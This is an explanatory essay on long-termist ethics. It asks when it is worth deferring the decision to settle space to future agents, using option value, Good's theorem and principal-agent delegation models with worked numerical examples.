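# When deferring a decision to future agents is valuable, and when it is not

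## The case for leaving the decision to later generations

In the ethics of the long-term future, deferral means leaving a decision to agents who will exist later. The decision is usually whether humanity should spread beyond Earth. These *future agents* are whoever ends up in control, and may be human descendants, digital minds or AI systems. If they will understand better than anyone does today what a settled universe would be like and what is worth wanting in it, there is reason to keep humanity alive and the choice open until they can make it. The *option value* of a choice is the extra expected value of keeping it open so that someone can make it later with better information.

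### A decision whose sign is unclear

Space settlement means any spread beyond Earth by a civilisation or AI that began with humans. It matters so much here because the reachable universe is very large, and a future with settlement would probably hold vastly more beings than one in which everybody stays on Earth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, conclude that nearly all the expected value of humanity's survival, or nearly all the expected harm, lies in futures with settlement.

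It is much harder to say whether the total would be good or bad. A crude way to estimate it is to imagine today's humans, farmed animals and wild animals spread over other planets, and to add up their welfare. Most human lives seem worth living. Most lives on factory farms probably do not, and the wild animals include enormous numbers of small creatures that die young and painfully. In a model of this kind by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, weights proportional to the number of neurons gave a positive total, and weights proportional to the square root of that number gave a negative one. At present, then, the answer more or less depends on which formula we use to weigh an insect against a person, and that is a weak basis for a judgment about the future of the universe.

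Moral disagreement also makes it hard to decide now whether to settle space. People with a disvalue-focused view think preventing bad things such as suffering matters much more than creating good ones. They may reject settlement even if most settlers would be happy, because more beings would mean more total suffering. The evidence is also thin, since people deciding today have only about two hundred years of industrial history from which to project perhaps 500 million years on Earth and far longer elsewhere.

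### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

Two economics papers, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974), set out the logic of irreversible decisions, with wilderness in mind. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners who spare the forest can still build the road in twenty years, but once they build it, they cannot get the old forest back. Clear-cutting removes the result of centuries of natural succession, and hardier plants may take over the cleared land.

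Mäler and Fisher, in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, set out the standard model. It has two periods, and a planner may develop a tract of land in the first, in the second or never. Development is permanent. Its later benefits depend on an unknown, θ, which the planner learns at the start of the second period. Let B₁ and B₂ stand for the benefits in the two periods, with 1 for developed land and 0 for preserved land. A planner who preserves the land now and chooses again after learning θ can expect

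B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

A planner who preserves the land now but fixes the second-period choice today, on averages, can expect only

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

In the first expression, the planner learns how much each use is worth before choosing between them, rather than after, as in the second. Choosing the better use in each case yields, on average, at least as much as always choosing the use that is better on average (a case of Jensen's inequality), so the first expression minus the second cannot be negative. Arrow and Fisher called this difference quasi-option value.

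Developing at once yields B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)] whether or not any news arrives, because it leaves no later choice to make. The prospect of news therefore makes only preservation more attractive. A planner who considers only averages will take the irreversible step too often. Henry showed that this holds even for risk-neutral decision makers, so the result does not depend on risk aversion.

The model applies to space settlement if we replace development with settlement. Suppose settlement has a 60% chance of being worth +100 and a 40% chance of being worth −120, and staying on Earth is worth zero (these numbers are invented).

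| Policy | If settlement is good (60%) | If settlement is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never settle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Settle regardless | +100 | −120 | 12 |
| Wait, learn the truth, settle only if good | +100 | 0 | 60 |

The option to wait is worth 60 − 12 = 48 units, which is the expected loss it averts (a 40% chance of losing 120). All of this value comes from the bad case, because in the good case agents who wait do the same thing as agents who don't. The calculation leaves out any losses caused by delay. If those are expected to exceed 48 units, through lives never lived or a catastrophe in the meantime, it is better to decide now.

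If the odds are reversed, so that settlement has a 40% chance of being good and a 60% chance of being bad, settling regardless is worth −32 and waiting is worth 40, so the option is worth 72. The option now determines whether survival is better than extinction. A pessimist would rate survival at −32, below an extinction that leaves the universe empty, if they think surviving humans will settle space regardless, but at +40 if they are confident that descendants will learn the truth and act on it.

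Later inquiry is unlikely to give perfect knowledge. If it reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, whether the truth is favourable or not, then at the original odds settling only after a favourable verdict is worth 38.4, and the option is worth 26.4. At 60% accuracy the option is worth 4.8. At 55% it is worth nothing, because settlement still has a slightly positive expected value even after an unfavourable verdict, so agents who follow the odds would settle anyway. Learning adds value only if it is accurate enough to change the choice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, makes the related point that delay gains nothing if more information cannot resolve the ignorance.

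Mäler and Fisher report a study of Khao Yai National Park in Thailand that divided the land into four plots and compared preservation, intermediate use and permanent development over three twelve-year periods. One unknown was the park's future value, which a viable elephant population would raise and a collapse in tourism would lower. The option value came to only 1.6% of the total, but it changed the decision about one inner plot. A planner using averages would have developed that plot, halving the local parkland, while a planner expecting to learn more would have preserved it. Mäler and Fisher suspect that the example understates option value, which grows when the possible outcomes are far apart. The possible outcomes of space settlement are about as far apart as in any case one could construct.

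The argument about forests may not fully apply to settling the stars. Its result holds for all-or-nothing choices, but *Information and the concept of option value* reports that some conclusions need modifying when development can come in any amount. Settlement could well happen by degrees. A civilisation might settle a few star systems, dislike what it found and stop, which would limit the harm but not avoid it.

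### Good's theorem and the later chooser

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a general form of this reasoning. For an agent who maximises expected utility, looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers expected utility. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) sets out the proof and traces its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

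In the proof, an agent must choose one act from several, is unsure which hypothesis about the world is true, and can first make an observation at no loss of utility. For each act j and each possible result k, let f(j, k) be the sum, over all the hypotheses, of the act's utility under that hypothesis times the probability that the hypothesis is true and the observation gives result k. An agent who does not look must choose a single act for all results, so the highest expected utility available is the largest value of f(j, 1) + f(j, 2) + … for any one act. An agent who looks can choose the best act for each result, so the highest expected utility available is the sum of the largest f(j, k) for each k. This second value cannot be smaller than the first, because the agent who looks can still choose the same act every time. It is larger unless one act is best whatever the result.

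In the 60/40 example, settling contributes +60 to the expected value if the news is good and −48 if it is bad, while staying contributes zero either way. Settling before the news arrives is therefore worth 12 on average, which is better than staying, but waiting for the news raises the expected value to 60 because the decision-maker can settle if the news is good and stay if it is bad.

All of this assumes that the person who gathers the evidence also makes the decision. In Torsell's presentation, the agent knows that after the experiment she will choose the act that maximises expected utility on her updated probabilities, and the utilities are hers throughout. This assumption is trivial for someone checking a weather forecast before a walk, but substantial when the decision is left to people centuries later, because the present generation is trusting strangers to share its aims, revise their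 beliefs rationally and be able to carry out what they decide.

The theorem does not support deferral unless future agents share our aims and act on what they learn. Suppose they learn the truth about settlement but settle in either case, because they compete with each other or do not care. The expected value falls back to 12, and their knowledge adds nothing by our present values. Suppose instead that their aims are the reverse of ours, so that they settle only when the result is bad. The expected value is then 40% of −120, or −48, and the present generation would have done better to decide for itself, even without knowing the truth.

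Good's theorem can also fail in other ways. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls its conclusion plainly false as a general claim and looks for the fault in the proof's presuppositions. One presupposition that matters for deferral is that finding out does not change what is at stake. Checking a barometer does not change the weather, but three hundred years of waiting may change what kind of civilisation would make the decision. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, notes that under rivals to expected utility theory, free information can make a chooser worse off. That dispute is less pressing here because the arguments about extinction use expected values anyway, and the main difficulty is who the later chooser will be.

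### Why extinction closes the choice

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought option value to bear on human survival in 2013. Anyone deeply uncertain about humanity's ultimate aims, Bostrom argued, should see "great option value" in preserving, and if possible improving, the ability to recognise value and steer the future by it. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a master's thesis in philosophy, breaks the argument into steps:

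1. People are profoundly uncertain about their ultimate aims.
2. Given such uncertainty, there is great option value in preserving the ability to recognise value and to steer accordingly.
3. Preventing extinction preserves that ability.
4. So preventing extinction has great option value.

The third step is a little stronger than what Bostrom wrote. Bostrom was writing about existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic failure of Earth-originating intelligent life to realise its potential. Humans might survive such a failure and still have no say in what happens next. Bostrom's hope also depends on the survivors having "great powers and a propensity to use them wisely". Preventing extinction is necessary for that but, as the thesis excerpt points out, does not guarantee it.

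William MacAskill, another philosopher, went further in a 2014 thesis, arguing that even people who suspect human extinction would be a good thing have strong reason to prevent it in the near term. The stakes are very high, extinction is irreversible, and moral understanding will probably improve over the next few centuries, as it has in the past. If humanity survives, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct in the future", or, as MacAskill thought more realistic, of greatly reducing the population.

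MacAskill illustrates this with numbers. Suppose that someone is 80% confident that adding new people to the world is bad and 20% confident that it is good, with one unit of value at stake per person either way. Suppose also that humanity would otherwise last another two million years at ten billion lives a century, or 2 × 10¹⁴ lives. Immediate extinction then looks like a large gain, worth 1.2 × 10¹⁴ units in expectation. Now suppose that humanity first spends 300 years on research that settles the question. If new people turn out to be bad, the delay has added 3 × 10¹⁰ of them, an expected loss of 2.4 × 10¹⁰ units. If they turn out to be good, the delay has saved the whole future, an expected gain of 4 × 10¹³ units, which is more than 1,600 times the expected loss.

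The case for waiting does not depend on research reaching certainty. By MacAskill's estimate, three centuries are around 0.02% of two million years. The chance that people will change their moral view during those three centuries is surely higher, perhaps 1% or more. Waiting is the better choice as long as that chance is well above 0.02%.

The calculation assumes that humanity would actually stop creating new people if it learned that doing so was bad. MacAskill's use of "always" relies heavily on the same assumption. If humanity didn't stop, the 80% case would bring the full two million years of harm, the expected value of survival would drop to −1.2 × 10¹⁴, and the pessimist would be right.

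Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider descendants who judge space settlement to be bad and refrain from it, or from any more of it. Future agents can use this *option to stop* without anyone having to die. It is easier to imagine a civilisation declining to leave its planet than ending itself on moral grounds, although declining is not easy if there is money to be made elsewhere.

According to the thesis excerpt, human extinction would be irreversible in the sense that matters even if another intelligent species later evolved, because no one could look at new information and choose to undo it. Such a species could evolve, since Earth may remain hospitable to complex life for several hundred million years or more. The excerpt also says that keeping an asset generally has option value when it is uncertain whether the asset will be needed, when the asset would be hard to recover, and when someone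 can choose later with better information. Human civilisation meets the first two conditions well. Critics dispute the third, arguing, in the words of one title, that *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*.

### A narrow and a wide sense

Much confusion about the size of this option value comes from using the phrase in two senses. In the narrow sense, it is the value of future agents being able to refuse to settle space, or to stop settling it, if they find that doing so would be bad. In the wide sense, it is the value of any change future agents might make after learning more, such as treating animals better, redesigning their institutions or settling space differently.

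In the 60/40 example, the narrow option raises the expected value from 12 to 60. If future agents in the bad case could also discover another way of settling, worth +30, the expected value would be 72. The extra 12 counts only in the wide sense.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss only the narrow sense, partly to avoid double counting. They note that a perfect estimate of the future's expected value would already include option value, since it is not a separate kind of value. In the example, the correct value of the future is 60 because its agents will learn and choose well, and the estimate of 12 is mistaken because it leaves out their ability to do so. Anyone who has already assumed that future people will notice and correct their errors has counted much of the wide option value and should not add it again.

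The two senses also differ in how likely the option is to do harm. In the wide sense, option value can be negative, since agents with bad values or poor judgement may use their freedom to abandon a good course for a worse one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that the narrow kind is very unlikely to be negative. They judge this by *reflected preferences*, the moral preferences a person would hold after ideal reflection with full information. For the option to stop to do harm, future agents would have to give up settlement for altruistic reasons in just those cases where people today would, on reflection, have wanted it. This could happen if, for example, a civilisation mistakenly came to abhor creating new life, but it would be an odd pattern for altruists in general. The more common failure is surely that future agents never use the option, in which case it has no value but does no harm.

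None of the critics discussed here proposes raising the risk of extinction, although an argument that the option is worth little can sound like an argument for letting humanity die out. Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge the option value to be fairly small, but they still find that reducing extinction risk is good in expectation on most of the moral views they consider, for other reasons. They raise a question about priorities, because if it were unclear whether survival makes the future better, people who want to improve the long-term future would have reason to put other work first. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues on separate grounds that many kinds of work could substantially improve the long-term future without reducing existential risk. A donor with a fixed budget therefore needs to know how large the option value is, even if it is clearly positive.

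## What future agents must know, want and be able to do

When someone else makes the later choice, Good's theorem no longer guarantees that waiting is worthwhile. Whether waiting is worthwhile then depends on how often that agent gets the decision right.

### Two kinds of mistake

In the 60/40 example, future agents can go wrong by settling when settlement is bad, or by holding back when it is good. Let r be the chance that they refrain when settlement would be bad, and w the chance that they wrongly refrain when it would be good. They collect the 60 expected units of the good case with probability 1 − w, and they incur the 48 expected units of harm in the bad case with probability 1 − r. Deferral is therefore worth

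60(1 − w) − 48(1 − r).

Settling now is worth 12 and deferring is worth 48r − 60w more, so deferring is better only if r is more than 1.25 times w.

| Future agents | r | w | Value of deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| Right four times in five | 0.8 | 0.2 | 38.4 |
| Settle regardless | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Hold back mostly in the wrong cases | 0.1 | 0.5 | −13.2 |
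| Always wrong | 0 | 1 | −48 |

Agents who decide by coin toss do worse than agents who never consider the question, because settlement is a favourable bet at these odds and turning it down at random loses some of its value.

In the case worth −13.2, the present generation would do better to settle at once, or even to rule settlement out for ever, than to defer the decision. This case can arise even if nobody wants suffering. Suppose that settlement would be good if the settlers were free and bad if they were exploited, and that the government making the decision fears rivals. It would hesitate to found free colonies, which might break away, but would readily found obedient ones. Such a government could easily refuse half of the good settlements and only a tenth of the bad ones.

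Both r and w count refusals made for any reason. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the option to stop is very unlikely to do harm, but they consider only agents who refrain on altruistic grounds. A civilisation might also stay at home because it is poor, timid or uninterested. Such motives probably raise r and w by similar amounts, and an equal rise in both makes deferral worse. Rozendal (2019) raises another possibility in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, the thesis that contains the excerpt *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*. If a small altruistic group could end humanity because the future looked terrible, a small ambitious group could also end it when the future looked excellent, which would count towards w.

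The figure of 1.25 comes from the formula pG/((1 − p)B), where p is the chance that settlement is good, G is the gain if it is, and B is the loss if it isn't. Deferral beats settling now when r/w is greater than this value. The more promising settlement looks today, the better future agents have to be at telling good cases from bad ones.

Pessimists instead compare deferral with an empty or unsettled universe, which is worth zero. If the odds are reversed, so that settlement has a 40% chance of being good, deferral is worth 40(1 − w) − 72(1 − r). Even agents who never turn down a good settlement must refuse a bad one more than 44% of the time for deferral to be worthwhile.

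Agents with r = 0.3 and w = 0 raise the expected value from 12 to 26.4 at the original odds. At the reversed odds, they raise it from −32, the value of settling regardless, to −10.4, which is still below zero. Two people could therefore agree completely about what future agents will be like and still disagree about whether to leave them the decision.

### The price of different aims

Economists have a well-developed theory of a similar problem, in which an employer (the *principal*) chooses whether to delegate a decision to an employee (the *agent*) who knows more but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström set up the standard model in the 1970s. It suits decisions about how much of space to settle, because the action is a quantity, such as the number of star systems, rather than a yes or no.

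Let θ be the action that is really best by the principal's lights. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between θ and the action taken. A principal who decides alone does not know θ and can do no better than choose its average value, so the expected loss is the variance of θ, which measures how uncertain the principal is. An agent who decides has seen θ, apart from an error e that averages zero, but would like an action b units higher. The agent therefore chooses θ + b + e, and the principal's expected loss is

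E[(b + e)²] = b² + Var(e),

because the cross term 2b·e averages out to zero. The principal should delegate when the square of the agent's bias, plus the variance of the agent's remaining error, is less than the variance of the principal's own uncertainty.

Suppose the present generation's uncertainty has a variance of 9, and future agents have a bias of 2 and an error variance of 1. The expected squared error is 4 + 1 = 5 if future agents decide, and 9 if the present generation decides now. Deferring is clearly better, even though future agents will predictably go further than the present generation would like. With the same error variance, deferring would remain better until their bias reached about 2.8.

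Because the loss grows with the square of the bias, small differences in aims do little harm but large ones do a great deal. An average bias of zero is no protection. If future agents are equally likely to want 4 units too much or 4 units too little, their average bias is zero, but the loss from deferring to them is 16 + 1 = 17. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) lets the agent's bias vary with the circumstances, and there too the principal's loss from an agent who is free to choose is the square of the bias in each circumstance. So it is not very reassuring that the values of later generations will probably be centred somewhere near our own, because the loss depends on how far from that centre they might fall.

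In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compares delegating a decision to an agent with asking the agent for advice and keeping the decision. An agent with different aims has a reason to slant the advice. Dessein shows that the principal prefers to delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. People today can't ask anyone in the year 2400 for advice. Their alternative to delegating is deciding in ignorance, which is worse than deciding on slanted advice, so deferral is somewhat easier to justify across centuries than within a firm.

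In another respect, deferring to future agents is harder to justify than delegating to employees, because the dead can't veto decisions as a firm can. Dessein finds that a veto usually makes the principal worse off, except when the conflict of interest is extreme, which is when the dead would most want one. They also can't do much to set limits. *Delegation without Priors* finds that a cap on the agent's action is the best arrangement for some patterns of bias, but somebody would have to enforce a cap on settlement for as long as it was meant to last.

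### Learning, and acting on what one has learned

In the simplest version of the model, the agent already roughly knows θ, but later generations will have to find it out, and they may not try very hard. In *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), learning takes effort and the agent starts with a leaning. Some agents in this model learn a fair amount, but their initial leaning distorts what they do so much that the principal would do better to act on current beliefs. A civilisation that has thought of expansion as its destiny for three hundred years could commission a very good report on the ethics of settlement and then settle regardless of the findings.

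Agents can also trust their evidence too little. *Confidence and Organizations* (2026) models agents whose information may be either true or pure noise, and who differ in how much they trust it. An agent with no bias on average and the least possible confidence acts just as the principal would have acted alone, so delegation gains nothing. If the agent is biased on average, the principal should delegate only if the agent has more than this minimum confidence. Descendants who had a vast literature on population ethics but trusted none of it would be like the least confident agent.

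*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent's different aims slightly outweigh its better information. The paper is about delegating to AI systems, but the arithmetic is the same for any agent. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8. She would get 2 on average, so she opens it. If she left the choice to Bob, he would first see one of the two amounts that the box does not hold. If he shared her aims, this information would raise her expected payoff to about 2.33.

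But Bob rates every result of opening the box either 4 units higher than Alice does or 3 units lower, with equal chances. If she hires him, her expected payoff over the twelve possible cases falls to about 1.92, so she should keep the decision. (Herrmann and colleagues score the two choosers differently, which gives a wider gap but the same verdict.) Bob's r is 0.5, since he refuses half of the bad boxes, and his w is 0.25. He knows more than Alice and avoids losses that she would suffer, but he is not quite worth hiring, because with these payoffs r would have to be more than 2.2 times w and it is only twice as large.

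Herrmann and colleagues also ask what it would take for Alice to leave Bob every decision, whatever it turned out to be. Hardly any real agent meets the standard, which is extremely high even when the two share the same aims. For any quantity, if Alice learned that Bob expected it to be at least a certain amount, she would have to expect at least that amount herself. If their aims may differ, she would also have to come to agree with Bob's preferences once she learned what he believes and wants.

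One might think that survival requires trust of this kind, because keeping humanity alive hands over all later decisions and not only the one about settlement. I doubt that the standard applies, though—

deferral can lose on some decisions and still come out ahead in total.

A larger worry is that future agents will face different decisions. Herrmann and colleagues call the set of options open to an agent its *reach*. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but Alice can open only three boxes, while Bob can open those three and two more that never lose. Because his options are better, Bob earns 1.9 on average and Alice earns 0.67. Even a hostile Bob could be worth hiring if the worst he could do was better than the best Alice could do alone. Greater reach can also add far worse options. Later generations may be able to create digital minds in enormous numbers,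 which nobody can do today, so the −120 in the example depends partly on what future agents have the power to do, and not only on facts they might discover.

### When nobody is in control

Delegation models assume that someone will make the decision, but in the future there may be no one who does. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention the objection that economic and political structures already settle most large questions, often in ways that few individuals would endorse, so the preferences of future agents may not determine what happens. They expect later generations to have better tools for reaching compromises, but accept that the objection has some force.

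The delegation rule can take this in with one more term. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers and not a result from economics. Suppose that future agents control what happens with probability c, in which case deferral costs 5 as before, and that otherwise events run on without anyone steering them, at a loss of 40. Deferral now costs

5c + 40(1 − c),

which is below 9 only if c is greater than 31/35, or about 89%. Improving the agents does not help very much. If they had no bias and made no errors, control would still have to be at least 77.5% likely.

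This comparison is a little unfair to deferral, because it assumes that a decision made today would last. If events are going to run out of control, they will probably undo today's treaty against settlement too. If a decision made now would fail in the same futures and with equally bad results, both options carry the loss of 40, and the choice again depends on the original comparison of 5 with 9. The 89% applies in full only to choices that nobody can undo. Extinction is one of these, so a pessimist about control may find it less repellent than other people do.

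### Better values, better judgement, and the will to act

Brauner and Grosse-Holz approach the question without a formal model. Deferral creates option value, they argue, only if future agents will decide about settlement better than people today could, by the standard of our reflected preferences. To do so, they must surpass us in at least one of these respects:

- their values
- their judgement of what settlement would be like
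- their willingness and ability to decide on moral grounds

The case for deferring to future agents on values rests on moral uncertainty. People in every period have tended to think their own values obviously correct, and later generations have usually disagreed. Anyone who expects their views to change on reflection should often prefer the values of people who have had more time to reflect, even if those values overlap only modestly with what they themselves would prefer after reflection. How likely later generations are to hold good values is a separate, large question.

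Progress in judgement seems the safest to predict. Future agents will probably know more about the universe, forecast better and reason more clearly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that competence can make up for imperfect agreement. Someone who cares only about X may get more of X from agents who care equally about X, Y and Z, if those agents are far more capable. This is plausible for goals that agents can pursue side by side. It is less plausible when agents are deciding whether to stop, because they then have to choose between goals. If X is the prevention of suffering, and settlement is good for Y and Z, competent agents will conclude that they should settle.

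Research also has limits. Rozendal expects neither the empirical nor the moral uncertainty to clear up soon, and points out that every known theory of population ethics has implications that many ethicists find unacceptable. Impossibility theorems explain why, by showing that certain attractive principles cannot all be true. Later generations can't change that, but they could come to agree on which principle to give up, and that might be enough for a decision.

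Future agents could know what is right and still not do it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore require that altruistic preferences make up a large enough share of what these agents want, since refusing to settle space could mean giving up a great deal of money. They also require coordination, because unless a single authority is in charge, a civilisation that has decided against settling space must make sure that none of its members leave.

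That requirement is hard to meet. If a hundred groups could each launch a settlement, and each would independently respect a ban with 99% probability, the chance that all of them respect it is only about 37%. The lack of coordination also nearly eliminates the opposite mistake, because one dissenting group is enough to start a settlement that the other ninety-nine have wrongly rejected. A civilisation without coordination therefore has r and w both close to zero, and settles whether or not settling is right.

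Someone who doesn't know which moral view they would reach on reflection can gain a lot by leaving a decision to wiser successors. But if their uncertainty comes from suspecting that future agents won't be altruistic, they gain nothing by deferring, however uncertain they are.

### Bostrom's list and Rozendal's grid

Bostrom gives a similar list in his 2013 paper on existential risk. He argues that humanity should aim for a position in which it has (a) far greater intelligence and knowledge, and far sounder judgement, (b) far greater ability to solve global coordination problems, (c) far greater technological capabilities and physical resources, and (d) values that have not been corrupted along the way and have, if possible, improved. Coordination and technology widen the range of things humanity can choose. Judgement helps it foresee the results of each choice, and uncorrupted values make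 it want the better result.

Most of these conditions match those of Brauner and Grosse-Holz, but they have no counterpart to (c). The difference makes sense because Bostrom describes a civilisation that could achieve a great deal, while they describe one that could decline to do something. Declining takes little technology beyond what is needed to monitor possible defectors. Technology also makes settlement possible, so if (c) arrives well before (a), (b) and (d), the decision will fall to people who are able to settle but not yet fit to judge whether they should. Bostrom says little about selfishness. A civilisation could have sound judgement and decent values, and coordinate well, yet still care more about its own comfort than about anyone its settlements would harm.

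Rozendal reduces all this to ability and motivation. Future agents must be able to change the course of the future significantly, and they must want to do so if the future looks bad. The ability probably combines power over the physical environment with coordination.

| | Motivated to change course | Not motivated |
|---|---|---|
| **Able to change course** | Option value | None: they could stop but don't want to |
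| **Unable to change course** | None: they want to stop but can't | None |

Only one of the four cells has any option value. The grid shows that Bostrom's original hope, and MacAskill's remark that humanity will always have the option of letting itself go extinct, both implicitly assume that future agents will be in that cell. But the grid is a little too optimistic, because it takes for granted that future agents know when the future looks bad. Adding knowledge as a third dimension gives eight cells, and still only one has option value.

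Counting cells says nothing about probabilities, of course. The cell that matters could be the likeliest of the eight.

### How the requirements combine

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that to refrain from settlement in practice, future agents would have to pass a threshold in every respect, not just be better than us in one. The threshold may be so high that a little progress creates no option value. Extra knowledge, for example, doesn't help if a civilisation can't restrain its members or doesn't care to.

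This seems right for any one future, but a little progress can still be valuable when nobody knows which future will come about. Suppose a civilisation needs a coordination score of at least 80 to be able to refrain, and the civilisations we might become are spread evenly from 0 to 100. One in five could refrain. If a reform today raised every score by 5 points, one in four could. Most of these possible civilisations would gain nothing from the reform, but it would raise our chance of being able to refrain by a quarter.

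The option loses value quickly if future agents must meet a high threshold in every respect. Suppose they have a 50% chance of meeting each of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's three conditions, independently of the others, and, for simplicity, that they never refuse a good settlement. Then r is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, and the option in the 60/40 example is worth 6 units out of a possible 48. If the chance of meeting each condition is 70%, the option is worth about 16.5 units. Even at 90%, it is worth only about 35, a loss of more than a quarter.

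The conditions do different work once mistaken refusals come back in. Let u be the chance that a civilisation comes to want to refrain when settlement is bad, m the chance that it mistakenly wants to refrain when settlement is good, and a the chance that it can enforce either decision. Then r = au and w = am, and the advantage of deferral over settling now is

a(48u − 60m).

Coordination multiplies the whole expression, so it changes how much better or worse deferral is than settling now, but values and judgement determine whether it is better or worse. If u is 0.5 and m is 0.1, full coordination makes deferral worth 18 units more than settling now, and half as much coordination makes it worth 9 more. If u is 0.3 and m is 0.5, full coordination makes deferral 15.6 units worse, and a civilisation that could never agree on anything would do less damage. All of this assumes that a ban on good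 settlements is as easy to enforce as a ban on bad ones, which may not hold if exploitation is especially profitable.

Multiplying the chances together also assumes that the conditions are independent, and they probably are not. For example, clear thinking helps with both science and moral reflection. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that averting many extinction risks takes coordination, so a civilisation that has survived long enough to spread through space is likely to be well coordinated. Suppose that half of the possible civilisations have a 90% chance of meeting each condition, and the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance of meeting each condition is still 50%, but the chance of meeting all three rises from 12.5% to about 36.5%, and the option is worth 17.5 units instead of 6. If every civilisation met either all three conditions or none, the option would be worth 24 units.

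The conditions can also be negatively correlated. A regime might achieve coordination by silencing people who would have raised moral objections to its plans, while a freer society might debate those objections well but enforce few of its decisions. If half of the possible civilisations had a 90% chance of coordination and a 10% chance of good values, the other half had the reverse, and all had a 50% chance of good judgement, each condition would again hold half the time on average. But all three would hold together only 4.5% of the time, so the option would be worth about 2 units.

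## Would future people hold good values and act on them?

Invented chances of 50% or 90% can illustrate how the requirements for deferral combine, but they don't measure how likely future agents are to meet them. Most people expect later generations to know more than we do. It is much less certain that those generations will want what we would want after reflection, or that they will act on it when doing so requires sacrifice. Most of the dispute about deferral is over these two uncertainties.

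### Parallel, orthogonal and anti-parallel preferences

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first distinguish two kinds of preference. A self-regarding preference depends on how things affect the agent who holds it, while an other-regarding preference remains even when the agent isn't affected. Other-regarding preferences need not be kind. A soldier who wants enemies dead so that his side can take their land has a self-regarding preference, but if he hates them and would want them dead even with nothing to gain, his preference is other-regarding.

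They then compare the other-regarding preferences of future agents with our reflected preferences. The two are *parallel* if future agents want exactly what we would want on reflection, and *anti-parallel* if future agents see value exactly where we see disvalue. They are *orthogonal* if each side is neutral about what the other cares about. A standard example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It is neutral about flourishing lives, just as we are neutral about paperclips.

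Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect few future preferences to be anti-parallel to ours, because there are far more ways to differ from us than to want the exact opposite. To illustrate, suppose each moral outlook is an arrow in a space of a hundred dimensions, one for each moral question, and future values drift until their arrow points in a random direction. The cosine of the angle between their arrow and ours is 1 if the two are parallel and −1 if they are anti-parallel. For random arrows, the cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and it falls below −0.5 less than once in a million draws.

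But it also rises above 0.5 less than once in a million draws. Random drift is as unlikely to produce values close to ours as values opposed to them, so optimism requires some force that pulls future values towards ours. For Brauner and Grosse-Holz, that force is moral reflection. Future agents who care about moral reflection will probably be better placed to do it than we are, and they may have new kinds of evidence, such as from machines that let one being sample another's experience. If they don't care about it, or if its end point depends heavily on where it starts, their values could end up almost anywhere. The values of digital minds might drift especially fast, because those minds would lack the common brain structure that keeps human cultures somewhat alike.

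Cruelty, hatred and revenge are common, and all of them aim to harm others, so human preferences are not random with respect to other people's welfare. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that most people would, other things equal, prefer everyone to be happy, and that few have a general wish for suffering. Societies ban hurting people but seldom ban failing to help them, so a wish to harm is harder to act on than a wish to help. In their view, most of the suffering that humans cause today comes from indifference or laziness, although they admit that this is hard to quantify.

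In one rough estimate, however, they assume that future agents will spend 40 times as much on aims parallel to our reflected preferences as on anti-parallel ones. They also assume a 20% chance that the universe already contains disvalue that future agents could relieve, and that a quarter of altruistic spending would then go to relieving it. On a disvalue-focused view, survival would then relieve about twice as much disvalue as it created. But at a ratio of 20 to 1 the two amounts would be equal, and at 10 to 1 survival would create twice as much disvalue as it relieved. Even 10 to 1 may be too high if "altruistic" includes people who think they are doing good by filling empty planets with animals.

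In the 60/40 example, deferral is worth 60 if future agents are parallel and can carry out their decisions, 12 if they are orthogonal and settle regardless, and −48 if they are anti-parallel. If the probabilities of these three cases are 40%, 59% and 1%, deferral is worth 30.6. Raising the anti-parallel probability to 10%, and lowering the orthogonal probability to match, reduces this only to 25.2. But the example assumes that the worst anti-parallel agents can do is settle when settlement is bad. Agents who set out to cause suffering could do far more harm.

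### Harm without hostility

An orthogonal preference is harmless only if acting on it doesn't conflict with the interests of anyone we care about. People who eat factory-farmed meat want the meat, not the suffering, and slave owners mostly wanted wealth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give both as cases where the side effects on the powerless outweighed the gains to the powerful. Even groups with good intentions can conflict in this way. Conservationists want to preserve ecosystems, and people concerned about wild animal suffering want fewer animals to suffer. Neither group opposes the other's aim as such, but they may want to manage the same forest in opposite ways.

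In a settled universe, the beings most exposed to side effects would be those that powerful agents create as tools. They might be insects released to make a planet habitable, or digital minds built for work, experiments or entertainment, and they could greatly outnumber the agents in charge. If those agents are indifferent to the tools' welfare, they will leave it at its default, which may be bad for animals. A fatal injury reduces an animal's expected number of offspring far more than a good meal increases it, so evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure. Designed minds would not face that evolutionary pressure, and nobody knows what their default welfare would be. Even a little concern from the agents could greatly improve the tools' welfare, unless suffering made the tools better at their tasks. Many of the most discussed s-risks are side effects of this kind.

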